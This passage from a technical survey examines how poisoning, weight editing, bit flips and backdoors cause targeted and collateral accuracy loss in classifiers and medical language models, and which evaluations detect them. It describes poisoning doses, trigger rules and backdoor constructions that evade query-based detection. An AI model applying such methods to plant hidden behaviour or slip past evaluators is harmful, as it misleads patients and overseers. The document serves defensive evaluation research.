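The average loss is 6.1 points. The two 32-bit ResNets have almost the same accuracy after the attack, but the larger one lost nearly twice as much. Its error rate on ordinary images almost quadrupled, from 3.9% to 14.9%. Comparing only the accuracies after the attack would make the damage to the two models look equal.

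The number of flipped bits is not a good guide to collateral loss either. The 8-bit VGG-16 had more than four times as many flips as the 8-bit ResNet-20 but lost only half a point. The location of the flips matters more, because changing a single bit in a 32-bit weight can reverse the sign or multiply the value many times over, while changing other bits makes almost no difference. Papers on bit-flip attacks often treat a low number of flips as a sign of stealth. Fewer flips may make an attack easier to carry out, but accuracy on non-target inputs still has to be measured separately.

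BridgeHammer and ROBBIN share authors and a method, and their figures for the 8-bit ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 are identical, so BridgeHammer doesn't independently confirm ROBBIN's results. Both papers also cover only a few networks, so they don't establish a typical accuracy loss for physical attacks.

Evaluators must also test the copy of the model that is running in memory, because the flipped bits exist only there and reloading the model from disk restores the original weights. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit which reloads the model will examine a clean copy. Both of its scores would then be those of the original model, even if the copy serving users had lost 11 points of accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared a digital fingerprint of the weights in memory with one from the original file just before the model began to answer queries. This check took at most about a fifth of a second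 for the 8-bit models and can detect the changes without a trigger or test images. It runs only once, so it would miss bits that an attacker flips later.

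## Medical language models trained on planted misinformation

A language model that gives medical advice answers in free text rather than with a fixed set of labels. If an attacker wants to corrupt its answers on one topic, such as vaccines, the target inputs are all questions on that topic and the non-target inputs are all other questions. Developers usually judge such models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of exam-style questions, and use these scores in place of overall accuracy. Researchers can measure the damage on the attacked topic by reading the model's answers and counting those that could harm a patient.

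### False articles in the training text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on The Pile, a large public text dataset, after replacing a small part of it with false medical articles. The poisoned models wrote harmful answers more often than clean models but matched them on medical benchmarks.

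The first experiments covered general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, with 20 topics in each field. According to the technology news site TechSpot, about 4.5% of the documents in The Pile mention at least one of the 60 topics. Alber and colleagues attacked some topics, using GPT-3.5 to write 5,000 false articles for each, and kept the others as controls. They report a total of 50,000 articles, enough for only ten topics, so this total is probably for one field, with ten topics attacked and ten kept as controls.

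Alber and colleagues trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters (weights). False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training text. These percentages are shares of all 31.4 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), although TechSpot describes them as shares of the relevant medical material. At 1%, a model was trained on 314 million false tokens. If these all came from one field's 50,000 false articles, at 600 tokens each, the articles would total only 30 million tokens, so each would have appeared about ten times in the training text.

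To test for harm, the researchers gave each model a short opening, such as a topic name followed by "treatment" or "risks", and let it continue. They then reviewed hundreds of passages by hand. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes this as a blinded clinical review, meaning that the reviewers did not know which model had written a passage.

Alber and colleagues then looked for the smallest share of misinformation that would increase harmful answers, using false articles about vaccines. More than 10% of answers were harmful when 0.01% of the training text was false, and more than 7% were harmful when 0.001% was false. In a model with 4 billion parameters, 0.001% was the smallest share that significantly increased harm. That is about a million tokens, or 1,750 articles, in a training set of 105 billion tokens.

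The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the increase was 4.8% with 0.001% poisoning. This figure must be in percentage points, because detecting a relative increase of 4.8% in such a low rate would take tens of thousands of passages. The evidence for the increase is not especially strong. Carew's summary for physicians gives a P-value of 0.038, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 26 if the poison had no effect.

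### Harm on topics nobody attacked

Harmful answers also became more common on the control topics, a collateral loss that the benchmarks also did not detect. Alber and colleagues, quoted in the news report *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, write that "poisoned models surprisingly generated more harmful content than the baseline" on concepts they had not directly targeted. Because there are so many untargeted topics, even a small increase on them could account for most of the extra harmful answers.

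One possible reason is that the topics overlap. A false article about one brain operation may mention others, so the poison may have contradicted some of what the model learned about control topics. The model may also have learned something more general about medical writing, for example that confident claims need not agree with the rest of the literature. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) describes a similar spread in work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to behave badly on one narrow task and found that they also behaved badly on unrelated ones. Testing control topics that none of the false articles mention would help separate the two explanations.

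The increase on control topics occurred at doses of 0.5% and 1%. The vaccine experiments used prompts about vaccines, so they don't show whether a dose of 0.001% has the same effect. The smallest dose may be much more selective than the larger ones, or its collateral harm may be too small to detect with a few hundred passages.

### Why the benchmark scores stayed the same

Alber and colleagues tested the models on five medical benchmarks with a total of 6,493 questions. Suppose that 1% of the questions, or 65, were about vaccines, and that accuracy on them fell by 4.8 points, the same amount by which harmful answers rose. The models would then get about three more questions wrong, lowering the pooled score by 0.05 points. On MedQA alone, which has 1,273 medical licensing exam questions, the expected loss would be less than one question. These benchmarks are a little like the face recognition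 benchmark that did not contain the target person, except that they probably contain a few relevant questions.

The models may also have had little accuracy to lose. A model with 1.3 billion parameters and so little training probably does little better than guessing on licensing exams. If so, the benchmarks could not have shown much damage on any topic, including the controls. An unchanged score is better evidence of low collateral loss when the clean model does well.

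Multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss misinformation that would appear in free text, because they count only the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Suppose that poisoning raises the probability of a false claim from 2% to 7%, and the correct option remains the most probable. The score doesn't change, but a model that writes by sampling from its probabilities will produce the false claim more than three times as often.

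Tian and Rizoiu found direct evidence of this difference when they trained models on false statements about capital cities. In three model families, a model sometimes ranked the true capital above the false one but named the false one when it wrote an answer. The reverse never happened. A test that only ranks the options could therefore miss a falsehood that appears in the model's written answers.

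They also trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After this training, 15 of the model's 36 answers about the fires included a claim of arson arrests, compared with one in 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. A benchmark question about the number would have missed the other eight, even though their central claim was also false.

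### Altered facts and an exam that did react

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, edited a finished model's weights instead of its training text. They changed one layer, about 1.1% of the weights, to replace one association with another. For example, they could make the model complete a sentence by saying that insulin treats low blood sugar instead of high. They tested 1,025 such facts on four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The false completions became much more likely, even with reworded prompts.

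They checked for damage to other knowledge in two ways. The first was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Perplexity did not change, but it is an average over all the text. If the attack made one token in 10,000 a hundred times less likely, perplexity would rise by only 0.05%. The result rules out broad damage to the model's language, but not damage to its knowledge of related medical facts.

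The second measure, locality, is better for detecting collateral loss because it tests prompts outside the scope of the altered fact. Han and colleagues found that their edit did better on locality than ordinary fine-tuning on the false statements, and inserted the false facts more reliably. Locality is a harder test when the prompts are closer to the altered fact, such as a question about another diabetes drug rather than one about a broken leg.

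Some evidence suggests that edits affect more than one sentence. After an edit linking aspirin to cancer treatment, the model's text contained more words such as "gene", "cell" and "chemotherapy". That may be what the attacker wants when someone asks about aspirin, but it would be collateral damage in an answer about something else.

Han and colleagues also wrote a false statement for each of 1,048 US medical licensing questions and used them to alter Meta's Llama-3 8B. The altered model gave a different answer to 36.0% of the questions. An attack that covers every question on a multiple-choice exam can therefore change many of the answers. This supports the idea that Alber and colleagues' benchmark scores stayed steady partly because few questions touched the poisoned topics.

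However, the 36.0% counts all changed answers, including wrong answers that became right or changed to other wrong ones, so it is not an accuracy loss. The exam also had no non-target questions. If all the edits were in the model at once, some of the changed answers may have come from general damage to the model. Editing half of the facts and testing the questions linked to the other half would have measured the collateral loss.

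### Three corrupted tasks and three benchmarks

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that target a task rather than a fact. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on patient notes paired with harmful advice. They corrupted three tasks separately, teaching models to discourage vaccination, recommend dangerous drug combinations or order unnecessary tests. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on clean advice.

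The table gives their results for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The benchmark columns show the poisoned model's score minus the clean fine-tuned model's score, in percentage points.

| Corrupted advice | Rate after clean training | Rate after poisoning | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends vaccination | 99.5% | 20.4% | −3.1 | −3.7 | −2.0 |
| Recommends a dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | −0.6 | −1.3 | −6.5 |
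| Recommends an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | +1.3 | +0.3 | +2.7 |

Yang and colleagues describe the benchmark scores as similar. That seems right for the model trained to recommend tests, which scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three benchmarks. But the vaccine model lost 3.7 points on MedMCQA, nearly four standard errors, and scored 2.5 points below the lowest of the three clean models. MedMCQA has 4,183 questions on more than 2,000 healthcare topics, so the loss is about 155 questions. Most of these are probably not about vaccines, so the loss is probably collateral.

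The poisoned drug model scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, 6.5 points below its clean counterpart. This drop looks larger but is harder to interpret, because the three clean models ranged from 61.6% to 67.7%. The drug model's counterpart scored highest of the three, so much of the gap could be ordinary variation between training runs.

Yang and colleagues could have learned more about collateral loss by testing each poisoned model on the other two tasks. If the model trained to discourage vaccines also began to recommend dangerous drug combinations, the harm would have spread much as it did to Alber and colleagues' control topics. Exam questions are a less direct test, since a model can choose the right treatment on an exam and still recommend a different one for a patient.

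### Which model to compare with

Fine-tuning changes a model even when the data are clean. Before Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it, Meta's Llama-2 70B recommended vaccination for 8.0% of patients. Clean fine-tuning raised this to 86.6%, and poisoned fine-tuning lowered it to 2.5%. The attack's apparent effect is therefore a drop of 5.5 points when compared with the original model, but 84 points when compared with the clean fine-tuned one.

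Measuring collateral loss against a model's score before training can exaggerate the damage done by misinformation. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a false fact about the spleen and tested it on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Its score fell by 8.0 points, but a model given the same amount of truthful training lost only 0.2 points less. Almost all of the loss came from forgetting caused by the extra training, not from the falsehood.

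The change in accuracy also varied widely by subject, which the average doesn't show. Compared with the original model, accuracy fell by 15.6 points in anatomy and 9.2 points in college medicine. These drops include the effect of the extra training, so measuring the harm from the false fact in each subject would require a comparison with the truthfully trained model.

Tian and Rizoiu continued training a finished model, whereas Alber and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, so this experiment is not a replication. It does show that misinformation can leave a larger and much newer model's score on a broad benchmark almost unchanged. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, report a similar result for continued training on misinformation. Moderate to heavy poisoning changed more than 55% of answers from true to false without lowering overall performance, although the models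 got worse at commonsense reasoning.

### Fever questions counted separately

If a benchmark contains enough questions on the attacked topic, evaluators can score them separately. In *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) targeted fever and split the 3,426 test questions in the Chinese version of MedQA by whether they contained the word; 183 (5.3%) did.

The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,300 correct examples about other topics and a varying number of false examples about fever. Each false example included an explanation of why its wrong answer was supposedly correct. The table gives accuracy losses in percentage points relative to the original model. The target share is calculated from the numbers of questions.

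| False examples | Loss on fever questions | Loss on other questions | Target share of new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3% |
| 63 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 6% |
| 125 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 13% |
| 250 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 5% |
| 500 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 7% |

Xie and colleagues call the attack with 125 false examples comparatively stealthy. It caused about 15 new errors on fever questions and 104 on the others. Overall accuracy fell from 82.0% to 78.5%, a drop of more than five standard errors. With 250 examples, the attack was no longer selective, because fever questions lost less accuracy than the others.

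The first row shows that about one point of the collateral loss comes from training on correct examples. Subtracting that point raises the target's share of the damage from 125 false examples only to about 16%. Each fever figure has a standard error of about 3 points, but no plausible error would put most of the damage inside the target.

Some of the collateral loss may result from how the questions were sorted. A word search is a crude way to identify questions on a medical topic: one about pneumonia that never mentions fever counts as non-target, while one that lists fever only as a wrong option counts as target. Xie and colleagues report results only for these two groups, so it is unclear whether the non-target errors were limited to closely related questions or extended to unrelated topics such as eye surgery.

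The attack failed when it changed the answers without adding false explanations. Accuracy on the targeted fever questions stayed at 79.8%, while accuracy on other questions fell by 1.3 points, so all of the measured loss was collateral.

The share of false examples mattered as well as their number. When Xie and colleagues doubled the correct examples to 2,600 and kept the 125 false ones, the loss on fever questions shrank to 1.1 points. For backdoors, by contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that as few as 250 documents were enough to poison models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean data there was. A backdoor trigger is usually a phrase that rarely appears in the training data, whereas false claims about fever compete with all the true information about fever in that data. It is therefore uncertain how Alber and colleagues'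 0.001% would translate to a much larger model.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues tried to repair poisoned models with safety instructions, retrieved research abstracts and further training on medical questions. None of these significantly reduced harmful answers. A separate program that checks the models' output worked better.

The program checks the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts stored as triplets, such as a drug, the relation "may treat" and a disease. GPT-4 extracts triplets from an answer. The program then matches each triplet's terms to the closest of 21,706 concepts and flags the answer if a resulting triplet is not among the graph's 416,302 facts.

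Alber and colleagues report that the check flagged 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall) and that 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision), for an F1 score of 85.7%. How good these figures are depends on how many of the test passages were harmful. The check's accuracy was 78.1%, which, combined with its recall and precision, implies that about 71% of the passages were harmful and that the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. A program that flagged every passage would have had an F1 score of 83%.

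Harmful answers would be much rarer in use. Suppose 7% of a model's answers are harmful, as in the vaccine experiment. Out of 1,000 answers, the check would catch 64 of the 70 harmful ones but also flag about 525 harmless ones, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. An operator who blocked every flagged answer would therefore withhold far more harmless answers than harmful ones.

The check can also miss harm that does not fit into a triplet, such as a dangerous dose of a drug that does treat the disease, or a missing warning. It can accept false denials as well, because when an answer says that a drug does not treat a disease, the program looks up the positive claim and reverses the result. If a real treatment is missing from the graph, a denial that it works passes as true.

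## Which tests reveal a targeted failure

Unlike researchers who attack their own models, an evaluator who receives a finished model doesn't know which inputs to test or whether anyone has attacked it. The table lists five tests, from coarse to fine, with what each requires and which kinds of target it can reveal.

| Test | Requires | Class | Subgroup | Single input | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
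| Overall accuracy | Labels | If common | If large | No | No |
| Accuracy per class | Labels | Yes | If a large part of its class | No | No |
| Worst-group accuracy | Labels and group annotations | If classes count as groups | If annotated | No | No |
| Automatic search for failing groups | Labels and a way to compare inputs | Usually | If its members are similar enough to group | No | No |
| Comparison with a trusted model | The trusted model | Yes | Yes | If in the test set | If in the test set |

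The last column assumes test data without triggers. If the evaluator adds the right trigger to the test inputs, even overall accuracy will drop.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy per class

According to NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025), standard metrics such as accuracy and F1 usually reveal an availability attack. Whether they reveal a targeted attack depends on the share of inputs it targets. Suppose a developer tests a clean model and a later version on separate sets of 10,000 inputs each, and the clean model scores 93%. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.36 percentage points. A test at the usual 5% significance level then has an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of about 1 point. An attack that reduces accuracy on one class to zero and leaves the other classes unaffected causes a fall that large only if the class makes up at least 1.1% of inputs.

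Random testing is very unlikely to find much rarer failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of triggering a failure that occurs on one in a billion inputs.

An evaluator can calculate per-class accuracy from the labels already in the test set. This would expose an attack like the one on trucks, as long as the evaluator knows the clean model's accuracy on each class. A confusion matrix also shows which labels the model assigned by mistake. If the model has become worse in general, its errors on trucks should be spread over several labels in roughly the same proportions as before. If nearly all of them are now "car", label flipping is a more likely cause. The matrix also shows some of the collateral damage, such as trams that the model now labels as cars.

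Per-class accuracy can still miss a failure on a small subgroup, because a subgroup that makes up 5% of a class can lower that class's accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

### How many examples a group needs

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tests each group of patients against all the other patients in the test set. When the rest of the set is large, nearly all the sampling error comes from the group itself, and the number of examples the group needs is about

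n = [ z √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is accuracy on everyone else and p₁ is accuracy on the group. The value of z sets how strict the test is (1.96 for a single test at the 5% level), and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If accuracy is 90% on everyone else and 80% on the group, n is about 86.

An evaluator who tests many groups has to use a larger z to avoid false alarms. The table gives the number of examples needed in each group when accuracy elsewhere is 90%.

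| Group's accuracy | One group tested | 100 groups tested | 500 groups tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 316 | 723 | 862 |
| 80% | 86 | 191 | 226 |
| 70% | 24 | 52 | 61 |

A test set needs about 19,000 examples to include 191 from a group that makes up 1% of the data, and 191,000 if the group makes up 0.1%.

This comparison can show that a group does worse than others, but not that its accuracy has fallen. To detect a 10-point fall, the evaluator needs about 200 examples from the group for each model if the earlier and later models are tested on different examples. If both are tested on the same examples, about 80 are enough when the attack only turns right answers into wrong ones, and about 155 when retraining also flips 5% of answers in each direction.

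Medical test sets often fall short of these numbers. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, divided patients into 78 groups with a median of 308 patients each. A group of 308 is large enough to detect a 10-point difference in accuracy after correcting for 78 tests, but detecting a 5-point difference takes about 700 patients. The smallest group had 30 patients, so a difference there would have to be about 26 points to be detected. If the audit measures missed disease, only patients who are ill count, and a group of 308 in which a tenth are ill has only about 31 of them.

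In a study of heart ultrasound, *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), the confidence intervals for accuracy were 21.1 points wide for white patients and 66.6 to 100 points wide for other groups. An interval of 100 points covers every possible accuracy, so it provides no information. The usual approximations are also less reliable in small groups. In simulations from *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), intervals designed to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 91.4% of the time with ten patients and 95.6% with 200.

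### False alarms

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of flagging a group with nothing wrong. Over m independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^m. According to *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025), this chance is more than 64% for 20 tests and more than 99% for 100. An evaluator who tested 500 healthy groups would expect about 25 false alarms, and roughly half of the flagged groups would seem to do worse than average.

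Worst-group accuracy has the same problem even without a significance test. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 100 groups of about 33 test images, the size of Jagielski and colleagues' face clusters, the worst group will typically score about 76% by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) points out that such corrections also make real failures easier to miss. In the table above, correcting for 100 groups more than doubles the examples needed. An evaluator can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. This seems better suited to a first search for attacks, because the evaluator can collect more examples from ten flagged groups and discard the one or two that turn out to be false alarms.

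*meval* (2025), a toolbox for this kind of analysis, warns that the number of groups grows quickly when evaluators combine attributes. Two sexes, five age bands, six hospitals and four kinds of scanner give 240 groups. In a test set of 10,000, the average group would have about 42 members, and many would have far fewer.

### Differences between training runs

More test examples reduce sampling error but do nothing about variation between training runs. If a group's accuracy has a standard deviation of σ between runs, and a researcher compares r attacked models with s clean ones, then

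variance of the measured loss = σ²(1/r + 1/s) + sampling variance

Suppose accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one attacked and one clean model, the difference in accuracy has a standard deviation of 4.2 points even on an unlimited test set, so two equally good training procedures would differ by more than 8 points about one time in 20. With five models of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between their average accuracies falls to 1.9 points.

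Three runs are too few to estimate σ. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true σ could be from about half to six times the measured value. Ten runs narrow this range to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the measured value.

Whether this variation matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A hospital deciding whether to use a particular model needs to know how that model performs on its patients, not how other training runs would have turned out. A researcher who says that an attack caused the loss has to rule out ordinary variation between training runs.

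### Hidden groups without an attacker

A model can fail on a hidden group without being attacked. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use "hidden stratification" to mean unrecognised subsets within a labelled class. The larger subsets dominate the average, which hides failures in the smaller ones just as it hides a targeted attack.

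One example is a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had one. The model's AUC, a ranking score, was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, apparently because the model had learned to detect drains. A missed diagnosis is most dangerous for the patients without drains, because they haven't been treated.

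In a second example, a model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but about a third of those the model missed.

The hip model also shows that worst-group accuracy can miss an attack. If an attack cut the detection rate for severely displaced fractures from 99.6% to 91%, worst-group accuracy would stay at 90.0%, because subtle fractures would still be the worst group. A better test for an attack is the largest fall in any group's accuracy since the last trusted version. A low score alone isn't evidence of an attack, because the model did badly on subtle fractures without any interference.

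Group annotations only partly solve the problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures don't always match the categories developers have recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives the example of image signal characteristics that clinical records leave out. Comparing patients by age, sex and hospital could miss a failure that depends on those characteristics.

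### When the model may abstain

Some operators let a model abstain when it is unsure and pass the case to a person. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that abstaining can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on the worst-performing group.

A model's margin on an input equals its confidence when its answer is right and minus its confidence when the answer is wrong. With a confidence threshold τ, the model answers correctly if the margin is at least τ, answers wrongly if it is at most −τ, and abstains in between. If a group has many confident errors, abstaining can remove more right answers than wrong ones.

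For example, let the margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1.5 for ordinary inputs and −0.25 for a hidden group that makes up 5% of the data.

| | Always answers | Abstains below a confidence of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90.7% | 97.5% |
| Accuracy on ordinary inputs | 93.3% | 99.1% |
| Accuracy on the hidden group | 40.1% | 31.8% |
| Share of the hidden group answered | 100% | 33% |

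Jones and colleagues observed this pattern in a model that classifies hair colour in photographs of celebrities. On the language task MultiNLI, abstaining on half of the inputs raised accuracy for every group, but it helped the worst group less (from 65% to 75%) than the second worst (from 77% to 95%). When they first trained the model with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group, abstention improved accuracy for every group. *Beyond Metadata* still calls group DRO the canonical approach in 2026, but the method requires developers to know the groups during training.

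A successful poisoning attack may make the model confidently wrong about its target. Abstaining on low-confidence inputs would then improve the overall score without protecting the target, so evaluators should measure each group's accuracy and abstention rate with the confidence threshold in place.

### Searching for failing groups

When nobody has annotated the groups, an expert can look through the model's errors for a pattern, which is how Oakden-Rayner and colleagues noticed the missing drains. They also clustered X-rays automatically by the network's internal features and compared clusters with high and low error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error one, so comparing the clusters would have led an investigator to the problem. On bone X-rays, the method failed to separate images with metal hardware from the rest.

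The spectral-analysis study suggests that such failures occur because training encourages a network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the task, so its features may not contain the information that defines a failing group. This may matter less for subpopulation attacks. Jagielski and colleagues found that clusters based on a network's last layer were easier to damage than clusters based on pixels, so the most vulnerable groups are also the ones this kind of search can find.

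*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines error slice discovery as finding groups of inputs whose average loss exceeds the population's by more than a set amount and whose members are as similar as possible. The search needs data that the model wasn't trained on, because a network usually fits its training data almost perfectly. Poisoned training data would be especially misleading, since a model that has learned the attacker's wrong labels appears to get those examples right.

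A search that selects inputs by their errors will find a group with many errors in any model. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore separates proposing groups from validating them. An evaluator can do this by searching one half of the test set and checking the results on the other. If the search proposes five groups, confirming a 10-point deficit in one of them takes about 123 examples of that group in the second half, or about 250 in the whole test set. If the evaluator instead forms 100 clusters without looking at the errors, no split is necessary, and confirming the same deficit in one cluster takes 191 examples from it, with a Bonferroni correction for testing all 100.

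Even a confirmed group may be misleading. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a search may return only the badly classified part of a recognisable category, while the model does well on the category as a whole. *GH-ESD* (2025) guards against accidental groupings by checking whether errors become steadily more common as inputs match the group's description more closely.

Published scores for search methods are a poor measure of false alarms. One measure in *CB-SLICE* (2026) matches each group known to fail with the closest proposed group, then counts how many of that proposal's top ten examples belong to the known group. A method could add a hundred spurious groups without lowering this score. Running the search on a clean model would show how many groups it flags when there is no attack.

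### Comparing answers with a trusted model

An evaluator who has a version of the model from before any possible attack can run both versions on the same inputs and list every answer that changed. This needs no labels, but someone still has to check which version is right.

The comparison can reveal even a small subpopulation attack. In Jagielski and colleagues' most damaging face experiment, the attack caused the model to misclassify about 13 of the 33 test images in a typical target cluster. At the rate for other images, the expected number would be one. Thirteen is far more than chance would produce in any of 100 clusters, whereas a 3-point fall in overall accuracy could have many other causes.

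The comparison can also reveal an attack on one image if the test set includes it. But retraining changes other predictions too, so the target may be hard to pick out. If two clean versions disagree on 3% of 10,000 images, the target is one of about 301 differences. Comparing an edited model with a clean copy of the same model avoids this problem.

The earlier model has to be trustworthy. If both versions learned from the same poisoned data, they may agree on the wrong answer.

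### Backdoors that no query can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that comparing a model with its clean original can completely fail to reveal a backdoor. The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the secret key is computationally infeasible.

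The attacker adds a signature check to a classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. With the secret key, the attacker can slightly alter any input to give it a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions).

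Some backdoors cause neither target nor collateral accuracy loss on any test set that an evaluator can feasibly build. No efficient test that relies only on queries is therefore guaranteed to find every backdoor, however many groups it covers.

The theorem does not apply to attacks that affect ordinary inputs. An undetectable backdoor requires triggered inputs to be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, so tests with enough examples can still expose a classifier that fails on trucks or on older men with beards. The attacker must also supply the model, which is more than a typical poisoning attack requires. The theorem covers only queries to the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who examines the weights.

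Their paper has a second construction, for certain networks with one hidden layer, that does withstand inspection of the weights. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. Detecting the tampering would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers assume to be hard. The NIST taxonomy calls these backdoors "information-theoretically undetectable", which would mean that even unlimited computing power couldn't reveal them, but the proofs rule out only efficient detection.

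*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) comes closer to that description. Its result covers deep networks whose fixed first layer randomly compresses n input values into m, with restrictions on the later layers. Even someone with all the weights and unlimited computing power can barely distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. The same quantity, ε, limits both the distinguisher's advantage and any loss of overall accuracy. It is roughly √(m/n), so an ε of 1% would take 10,000-fold compression, ignoring the constants and logarithmic factors that the theorem leaves out. This backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, whereas in the 2022 constructions a slight change to the input reverses the answer.

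Backdoors are harder to hide when the attacker installs them through data poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can teach a model their secret trigger rule only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can learn it by repeating the training, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

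Kaneko tested this on four language models with two secret rules for sequences of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended on one position and the hard rule on a weighted sum of all 16. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both sets of models did no better than guessing.

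The proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that one exists. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and getting these may be the hardest part. Kaneko had some success finding them with an existing search method when the trigger combined up to eight phrases, but most attempts failed with ten.

The same experiments show that ordinary backdoors can be easy to detect. Kaneko also tested three published attacks with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style or word statistics. The models gave the attacker's response to 76–89% of triggered inputs and 9–18% of untriggered ones. The most selective attack had rates of 89% and 9%. If 1% of inputs carried its trigger, about nine in ten of the attacker's responses would go to people who hadn't used it. If the model responds to ordinary prompts as it did to the untriggered test inputs, a sample of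 50 would almost certainly expose the attack.

It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the defender picks a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u, compute y − u, and add the two results. Each calculation appears random, so an attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular x and y gains nothing. All three steps are right together at least 55% of the time, and repeating the process and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

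This works because addition has a structure that lets the defender replace one question with several random ones. The 2024 paper proves similar results for data whose true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules. Nobody has shown that recognising trucks or faces has such a structure.

### Systems already in use

Once a system is in use, true labels may arrive late or never. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical tax authority that uses a model to choose which returns to audit and approves the rest unseen. A dishonest developer could make the model pass returns from a secret list of favoured people. Those returns would never be audited, so accuracy measured on audited returns would not include the errors.

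Operators can monitor how often a network gives each answer without needing labelled data. If Dahme's clean network recognised trucks, the attack would have cut its "truck" answers from about 27 per 1,000 vehicles to about one. A drop like that is easy to notice, although a road closure could also cause it. This monitoring is much less useful for small subgroups, because their errors hardly change how often each answer appears.

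A small random sample of answers, labelled by hand, can show whether there is a targeted failure if it is drawn from the class to which the missed inputs are assigned. After the attack, the missed trucks make up about 3% of the vehicles labelled "car", so checking 100 of those at random would find about three trucks. Checking only the vehicles labelled "truck" would never find the missed ones. If a trusted earlier model is available, it makes sense to start by labelling the inputs on which the two models disagree, and then to label some on which they agree, in case both are wrong.

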